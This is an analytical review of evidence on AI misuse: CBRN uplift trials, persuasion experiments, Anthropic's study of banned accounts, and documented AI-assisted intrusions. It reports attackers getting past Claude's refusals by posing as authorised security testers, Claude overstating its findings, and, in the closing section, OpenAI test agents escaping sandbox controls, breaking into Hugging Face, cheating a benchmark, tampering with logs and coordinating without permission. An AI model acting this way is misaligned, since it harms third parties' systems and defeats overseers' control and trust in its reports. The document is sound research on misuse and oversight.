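Most other human trials have asked for plans instead of laboratory work, because plans are cheaper and safer to test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial from Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants had some scientific training but were not experts. One group planned with only a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

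Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. In other areas, the model's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's, but they did not confirm that the plans improved. A test that graded only the instructions would have exaggerated the danger. Even the radiological result depends on specialists' opinions of whether a plan would work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial from November 2026. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already available. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot measure the total uplift. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable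 models. Those trials would be a better guide to the current threat than further planning exercises.

### Anthropic's two determinations

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The participants in the novice trial had similar backgrounds. Most were undergraduates, and about four-fifths came from scientific or technical fields.

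Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Treating a model as dangerous does not require proof that a novice could build a weapon with it, so Anthropic's determination is compatible with the inconclusive trial, which also used older models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

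Anthropic's evidence on CB-1 is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, in part because the model gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. Saving experts time is not direct evidence that the model could enable a beginner. *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card, notes that Mythos Preview reached the top of many concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusions depended on judgement. Anthropic thought that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but said it was uncertain about this.

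The finding that models have not reached the threshold for novel weapons is less secure than it sounds. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It had changed the threshold's wording shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the current one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the work. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The judgement on Mythos 5 would have been harder to defend under the older text.

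Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after both automated tests and tests run by people. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence points out how much this conclusion depends on the tests run by people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Tests run by people can measure more than a quiz can, but they take longer, and a company that releases a model every few weeks may struggle to repeat them each time.

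### Meta's threshold for fraud

Fraud requires no laboratory, and an agent can do much of the work on a computer. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, keeps Cyber 3, the outcome covering significant financial loss from large-scale scams. In the scenario behind it, AI automates choosing victims, messaging them, slowly building their trust and moving the money, at much lower cost than would be possible without frontier AI. Meta's examples of the necessary abilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money with little human help.

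For hacking, Meta sets numerical triggers for further testing, such as 75% success within ten attempts on simple puzzles. It sets no such number for fraud (Cyber 3). Instead, it asks experts what holds scammers back, then designs tests of whether a model removes those obstacles. Meta also tracks only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Large fraud losses alone therefore don't meet the threshold.

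### How persuasive the models are

One possible bottleneck is the supply of people who are good at persuading strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a non-political chat.

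| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. A fraudster could benefit from the fact that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants largely could not tell them apart.

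In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This might matter for frauds that depend on keeping a victim's trust for months, but not for those in which the victim has already paid.

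These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people skilfully through text, which is one part of Meta's scenario. They are much weaker evidence about fraud. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation of about ten minutes and were giving away money they had only just received. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is harder, and a scammer must also find the victim, avoid the platform's checks and get the money past a bank. The model was also raising funds for a real charity, so the experiments did not test whether it would refuse to help with a scam.

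### What the losses show

Estimates of fraud losses vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds AG Warning About Scams on Meta Platforms, Urges Direct Action* (2026) estimates the true cost of scams in the United States at $119 billion, compared with $16 billion in reported losses. Both figures cover all scams, and neither separates out those that used AI. If the higher estimate is right, victims report about 13% of what they lose. If that share rose to 15%, reported losses would increase by about a tenth even if actual losses stayed the same, so a moderate effect of AI would be hard to see in the reports.

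AI would have to account for only about 8% of the $119 billion total to add $10 billion, the lower end of what the Frontier Model Forum counts as large-scale damage. But scams were already a huge business when agents could do far less. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* relays a Reuters report that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This figure is Meta's income rather than victims' losses, and it is not specific to AI.

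Meta's "net new" condition requires comparing what criminals achieved with AI to what they could have achieved without it, and none of these totals allow that comparison. A count of the scams in which criminals used AI would be more informative, but it would still include scams that would have succeeded without AI.

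## What records of banned accounts show

Companies that run AI models can examine what a customer asked for and what the agent then did. This gives them more direct evidence of criminal use than laboratory tests, which cannot show whether criminals actually use AI agents.

### How a case reaches the public

Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence staff, then bans those that broke its rules. Only some of the bans appear in public reports, either as case studies or in statistics. A user therefore appears in these reports only if the developer notices the misuse and has enough detail to describe it. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware never appear in them.

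OpenAI mostly publishes case studies, and its choice of cases varies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, describes ten cases that include cyber threats, scams and influence campaigns. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns. This difference does not show that hackers stopped using ChatGPT between the two reports.

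OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one developer may see only a single stage of it. Developers privately share some of what they find. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, describes an agreement under which the Forum's six members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

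### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity and matched the user's methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the catalogue, tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access, and techniques are ways of achieving them, such as phishing.

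The study recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, counting narrower variants. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude in various ways.

| What the user did | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Used at least one method of evading defences | 84.4% |
| Misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 80% |
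| Sought help developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguised malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Bypassed or disabled security tools | 54.9% |
| Gained higher privileges or caused damage | 22.5% |
| Moved from one machine to others in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of Claude's help went into preparing attacks and hiding them. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

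Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- The model's contribution, up to 35 points, covers how far the model can enable the requested harm and which product the user chose. Agentic coding tools and direct connections from the user's own software earn the most points, because they can automate actions.
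- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them reduces the risk to zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead because they want to notice dangerous accounts early. An account whose user has written working malware but has no known victims might get 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact, for a total of 60. The score therefore ranks cases by how much concern they deserve, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

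Each account's total score places it in a low, medium, high or critical tier. The share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months.

### Why lateral movement and the rising scores matter most

Lateral movement is better evidence of autonomous attacks than the figure for Claude Code, because a criminal can use a coding agent just to write a program and then run the attack by hand. An intruder moving between machines does not know in advance what the next one will contain, so each step depends on the result of the last. A computer-using agent's loop can take over this kind of work, and AISI's simulated networks test for it. If attackers are delegating whole intrusions to agents, lateral movement should become common in the records. If the change between the half-years reflects what attackers do, they are moving quickly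 towards more dangerous uses.

Even the 6.5% does not measure autonomy. Anthropic gave 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, to the American telecoms company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that the data include both users who had the model write code for a technique and users whose agent carried it out. ATT&CK also has no entry for an agent that chooses its own next step. By Verizon's count, agents carried out lateral movement for at most 54 of the accounts, and possibly far fewer.

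The low figure could also understate what the attackers intended. The record ends when Anthropic bans an account, so a user banned while writing malware never reached a victim's network with Claude. Others may have switched to a different model or to conventional tools once they were inside the network.

### Did attackers change, or did the measurements?

The rise in scores is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts were split about evenly between the half-years, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points, and the actual gap was 22.6 points.

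Better detection is a more serious possibility, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Suppose attackers behaved the same way all year. The share of accounts above low risk would still rise from 33.5% to 56.1% if Anthropic became about two and a half times as likely to find and include them, relative to low-risk accounts. That would be a large but not impossible improvement in one year for a company that was building new classifiers.

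The scoring method could also have raised the figures. Claude Code was a month old when the study began, so its use probably grew among customers of all kinds. A criminal who switched to it from the chatbot would score higher without becoming more ambitious. However, Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users who kept to the chatbot, the coding tools or direct connections, which suggests that the choice of product explains little of the rise.

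Claude graded each user's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. When Guru and colleagues removed this grade, the ranking of accounts hardly changed: its correlation with the original was 0.96, and the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order. Claude's grading therefore did not decide which accounts looked most dangerous. But the test does not rule out that Claude graded more generously later in the year, moving accounts from low to medium. Anthropic could check this by recalculating both half-year figures without the points for skill and choice of product.

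The users' requests changed much less than their scores, which is the best reason for caution. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts to exploit, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Requests for help developing capabilities fell by 12%. These changes fit the claim that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, but they are small. If many accounts had scores just below the medium tier, a slight increase could have moved a lot of them into it.

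According to Verizon, fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical. Even if all 39 accounts that Anthropic added for the final month had been rated that high, the share would have been below 6%. The rise was therefore mainly a shift from low to medium.

### What the sample leaves out

Anthropic banned more accounts than the 832 in the study, which includes only accounts whose records had enough detail to map. This could greatly distort the percentages, because an agent that works for hours leaves a longer record than a few questions to a chatbot. Suppose 400 of 1,000 banned users had used a coding agent, and 60% of their records were detailed enough, compared with 10% of the other users' records. The sample would contain 240 agent users and 60 others, so agent users would make up 80% of the sample but only 40% of the bans.

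An opposite bias may make the records undercount agentic misuse. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, monitors missed more of the harmful computer tasks than of the ordinary harmful requests. If Anthropic's detectors have the same weakness, many agentic cases never led to a ban. Skilled attackers may also hide their activity better. Nobody outside the company can tell which bias is larger.

The study also lacks a denominator, such as the total number of banned accounts or of attackers who use AI. A rising share can't establish Guru and colleagues' conclusion that the number of attackers who use AI is growing. The share of medium- or higher-risk accounts would have risen by as much if their number had stayed the same and the number of low-risk accounts had fallen by about 60%.

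There is also no comparison group of similar attackers who worked without Claude. Guru and colleagues describe the "uplift" users received, but their score measures how worrying a case looks, not what the user could have done with other tools. They also report that low-skilled and moderately skilled users increasingly sought help with live operations. That would matter for the frameworks' scenario of a novice attacker, but someone's skill is hard to judge from conversations in which an AI does much of the work.

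The link between lateral movement and high scores has a similar problem. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues treat this as a sign of how much the model helped, but the scoring method gives such activities the most weight, which explains some of the difference.

The raw counts are more reliable than the percentages. About 670 banned accounts misused a coding agent, and 54 used Claude for lateral movement. Selection bias cannot account for these cases, although Anthropic may have misjudged a few and one person may have held several accounts. The study also gives good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to judge danger. The group behind the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which delegated much of its work to Claude Code, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while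 several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The study is therefore strong evidence that criminals use agents and that some do so inside victims' networks. It is only moderate evidence that such use is increasing, since better detection could account for much of the change. It can't show what proportion of attackers use agents or how much they gain from them.

### What other companies have found

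Other companies' reports support the conclusion that attackers use AI routinely, and some draw on evidence from victims. Google's threat researchers combine what they see on its Gemini model with investigations of break-ins. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing a shift towards "industrial-scale" use.

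Microsoft's annual security report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on the company's monitoring of its customers' systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft found that some Chinese state groups use AI to look for software flaws, and that Russian groups use AI-generated tools. North Korean groups use AI to invent identities for people applying for remote jobs, and some have tried using agentic workflows to release malware faster.

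Most of this activity uses familiar methods. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found attackers adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI's later cases, which included romance scams and fake legal services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes Microsoft's view that "none of these represent new attack methods", although attackers now complete some stages in minutes instead of days.

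Verizon tried to measure how novel the techniques in Anthropic's data were by counting how many known malicious programs already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were used by only one known program or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

Verizon's analysis is good evidence that the individual techniques are old, but much weaker evidence that the attacks are old, because it could find only techniques that ATT&CK already lists. An agent that chained 30 ordinary techniques together without supervision would look entirely conventional by this measure. Verizon acknowledges that the more novel cases involve such combinations. The analysis also uses the same accounts as Anthropic's sample, so it is not an independent check on that sample.

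Google has reported some uses of AI that seem new. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware in active use that changes its behaviour while running. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) explains that some malware requests new code from Gemini during an attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. The case resembles what several frameworks describe, though Google does not claim to be certain that the attacker used AI.

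### A disagreement about phishing

Phishing made up 44% of the methods of initial access in the records of AI use that Anthropic gave Verizon. In Verizon's own records of successful breaches, however, the share that began with phishing has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced criminals write better English without making their messages more successful against organisations. It did not study fraud against individuals.

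Microsoft's figures appear to contradict this. Phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions its staff investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. But Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the share for social engineering, the manipulation of people, fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so Microsoft must count the two separately. Together they rose only from 22% to 30%, so some of the increase in phishing may come from how investigators classified the cases.

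The two companies also study different victims, and Microsoft's data extend to a later date. Phishing may have become more effective in the most recent months, but neither company's figures separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

Microsoft and Verizon both report that attackers are exploiting more software flaws. In Microsoft's data, the share for attacks on applications exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24%. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. The announcement says AI has sped up attacks from months to hours, a stronger claim than the report itself makes in its analysis of AI misuse. The trend fits what AI models can now do, but slow repairs and the growing number of known flaws could also cause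 it.

### Frequent use and severe harm

Records of banned accounts are much better evidence of how often attackers use AI than of how much damage they cause. Anthropic gives impact points for potential consequences as well as actual ones, so a high score does not mean that anyone suffered a loss.

Estimates of the damage are scarce and come mainly from companies that sell security products. IBM (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks increased by 56% in a year and added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. Some of the extra $1 million may arise because attackers use AI more often against large companies, where any breach is expensive. If the figure is right, 10,000 such breaches would add $10 billion in costs, enough to meet the Frontier Model Forum's definition of large-scale damage but far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

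More frequent attacks could still change which organisations are harmed. Meserole points out that small water companies, hospitals and local governments often have weak defences but were not worth a skilled attacker's time. Automation reduces the effort needed to attack them, so existing methods could seriously disrupt them.

Averages are least useful for the rare, severe attacks that the frameworks were written to prevent. The median account in Anthropic's study would look the same whether or not the sample included GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Investigators have to judge such attacks case by case, by establishing what the agent did, what people did, and what damage followed.

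## Documented attacks, and agents that acted without an attacker

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original account of GTG-1002, the company's label for a group that used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gives no exact number.

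The operators built a scaffold that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and only the scaffold kept track of the whole attack.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
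| Exploring | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Nothing beyond the initial instruction |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use them |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened | Whether to use the passwords, and whether to enter the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy | What to take and keep |
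| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently, which other teams would take over the access |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples. Their share of the decisions was far larger, because they chose the victims and authorised the break-ins and thefts. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic put the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. It also wrote there that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to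 thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

Claude frequently overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors should be easy to remove, since a scaffold can test whether a password works. Judging whether a document is worth stealing is harder to automate.

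### The security researchers' objections

Many security researchers doubted the report. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict, "90% Flex 10% Value". Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) says that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the campaign. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm the victims, the number of intrusions or the link to China. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

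Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells the model and its report advises security teams to adopt AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an American senator who had reacted with alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun worked for a competitor, so he was not neutral either. A commercial motive is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but it does not make the account false. Anthropic also disclosed that attackers had deceived its model and that the model had invented results, which could put off customers.

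Other objections concerned the attack itself. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic agrees that the tools were overwhelmingly standard open-source programs, but claims that who operated them was new. Some researchers disputed that too, because in their experience agents needed human input to complete tasks of many steps and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. This is no longer true in general, since by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company without help. That makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, though it does not prove that an earlier model did something similar in September 2025.

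TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The control experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests an answer, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing once its tasks had no malicious purpose. GTG-1002 likewise used a cover story that gave its tasks an innocent purpose.

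Anthropic has since written about the case twice more. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues listed critical infrastructure among the victims, which the original report had not. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, whereas the 2025 announcement had expressed high confidence that it was. It also claims that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Both accounts add detail, but neither is independent confirmation. The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic describes, but the 80 to 90% figure is only the company's estimate.

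### The extortion of 17 organisations

Three months before GTG-1002, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in government, healthcare, emergency services and religion, and had threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month. The criminal relied on the threat of exposure alone, rather than encrypting the victims' files as ransomware gangs do.

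Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped during the break-ins, disguised malware and sorted the stolen records. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, the attacker claimed to be an authorised security tester, this time in a file of standing instructions that Claude read in every session.

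Anthropic's two reports describe Claude's autonomy in the extortion case differently, though both descriptions can be true. In August, the company emphasised that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in that case, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone. Anthropic published simulated attack notes and ransom demands, not the originals.

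The report does not state whether anybody paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the $10 billion threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's definition of large-scale damage. For a hospital or an emergency service, the exposure of patient records may matter more than the money.

### Two cases from outside the model developers

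Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. These devices protect company networks and let employees connect from outside. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that the attacker got in through administrator login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second identity check. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the devices.

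The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. In several organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of login credentials and targeted the backups, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware. AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

The attacker left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, so more is known than usual about what failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or had closed the relevant connections. AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not adapt and moved on to easier victims.

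That failure is only partly reassuring. AWS describes an attacker who mostly took plans and programs from AI services and struggled to repair them when they failed. An agent that corrects its own failed commands could overcome some of the problems that defeated this attacker. It still could not break into systems whose owners had fixed the known flaws, unless it could discover new ones.

In the other case, an unknown person used Claude to attack Mexican government networks, according to findings by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker had Claude look for weaknesses in the networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. The attacks began in December 2025, and the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.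 Check Point Research attributes the campaign to a single operator who had broken into nine agencies by mid-February. According to SC Media, the attacker used 20 security flaws that Claude had identified, and the victims included Monterrey's water utility.

In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier quotes a press report that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent, but then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker again posed as an authorised security researcher.

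The evidence for this case is stronger than for GTG-1002, because Gambit recovered records of the attack and Anthropic banned the accounts after its own investigation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, appears to connect Gambit's findings with activity that continued until June, in which the attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to solve problems during their operations. But Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismiss the reported breach. The bans support the claim that somebody misused Claude, but they do not show what was taken. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so if the figure of 195 million records is right, it must include companies, duplicates or old entries.

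### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report describes several more groups, including suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. After breaking into one software provider, they extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work, and the operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing from. In a separate attack on another software provider, an affiliate used Claude to help steal data from thousands of client organisations.

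GTG-20006 is a far more skilled group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. People stepped in mainly to improve these workflows. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. A separate Microsoft report from July gives this case some outside support by describing one of the group's methods, an attack on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi.

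A third group, GTG-10007, worked from China and included two computer science undergraduates. Its agents searched for unknown flaws in security products while the operators were away. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product, but its hands-on break-ins often depended on weak or stolen passwords. One of the students had interned at a security company, so the group's members were not beginners in the frameworks' sense.

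### The cases compared with the thresholds

| Case | Attacker's skill | Agent's share of the work | Target's defences | Harm | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Unclear; wrote a detailed guide for the agent | Large, under a person's direction | Mostly unknown; the attacker looked for vulnerable systems | Data stolen from perhaps 17 organisations, payments unknown | Only the model's developer |
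| GTG-1002, 2025 | High | 80–90% by the developer's estimate | Unknown | A handful of intrusions, private data stolen | Only the model's developer |
| FortiGate, 2026 | Low to medium | Planning, programming and writing commands | Weak | More than 600 devices breached, credentials stolen | A cloud provider, from the attacker's own files |
| Mexico, 2026 | Unclear | Thousands of commands, share unknown | At least 20 exploitable flaws | 150 gigabytes stolen, disputed by two agencies | A security firm; the developer banned the accounts |
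| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Mixed | Nearly all in one breach | Often bypassed with stolen credentials | Data from thousands of organisations stolen | Only the model's developer |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | High | Most stages, including rebuilding malware | Security products that the agents learned to evade | Government email and identity records stolen | The developer; Microsoft on one method |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | Trained students | Unattended search for flaws, with people involved in break-ins | Mixed; weak passwords in some break-ins | Student and citizen records stolen | Only the model's developer |

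No row clearly shows a novice mounting a sophisticated attack. The FortiGate attacker came closest to being a novice, but the attack was large rather than sophisticated and failed against good defences. It fits Microsoft's wording, which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks, less well than it fits the concern that many mediocre attackers will each improve slightly. The ShinyHunters cases give some support to Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", since the operators stole from networks they did not understand. But they belonged to an established criminal scene, and it is hard to tell how much they could have done without AI.

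The evidence for autonomous attacks is stronger. OpenAI's Critical threshold allows the user to supply a general goal, so an attack can still meet it if a person only named the target. GTG-1002 does not meet it, because people approved each exploit and each theft. The ShinyHunters breach that exposed roughly 200 of a software provider's customers is a better match, if Anthropic is right that agents did nearly everything after the operators had obtained a way in. But OpenAI's thresholds also require hardened targets, and none of these accounts describes the victim's defences well enough to judge whether they were hardened. GTG-10007's research resembles the other part of the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws, but it covers a narrow class of products and people checked the results.

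None of the cases approaches the frameworks' definitions of catastrophic harm. The attackers mostly stole data, and nobody has reported a death or the destruction of an essential service. Some attackers reached systems where they could have done more harm, such as a water utility's, and one group claimed to have reached the controls of home electric-car chargers.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

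In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, without being asked to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. The main cause was a highly capable research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI used only internally.

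Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack of several days that the agents coordinated on a shared message board without permission. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that there were about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July, each in its own sandbox. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

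The agents were therefore trying to do well on a test. They had no use for Hugging Face's data in the way a thief would, but they still gained unauthorised access to another company's systems.

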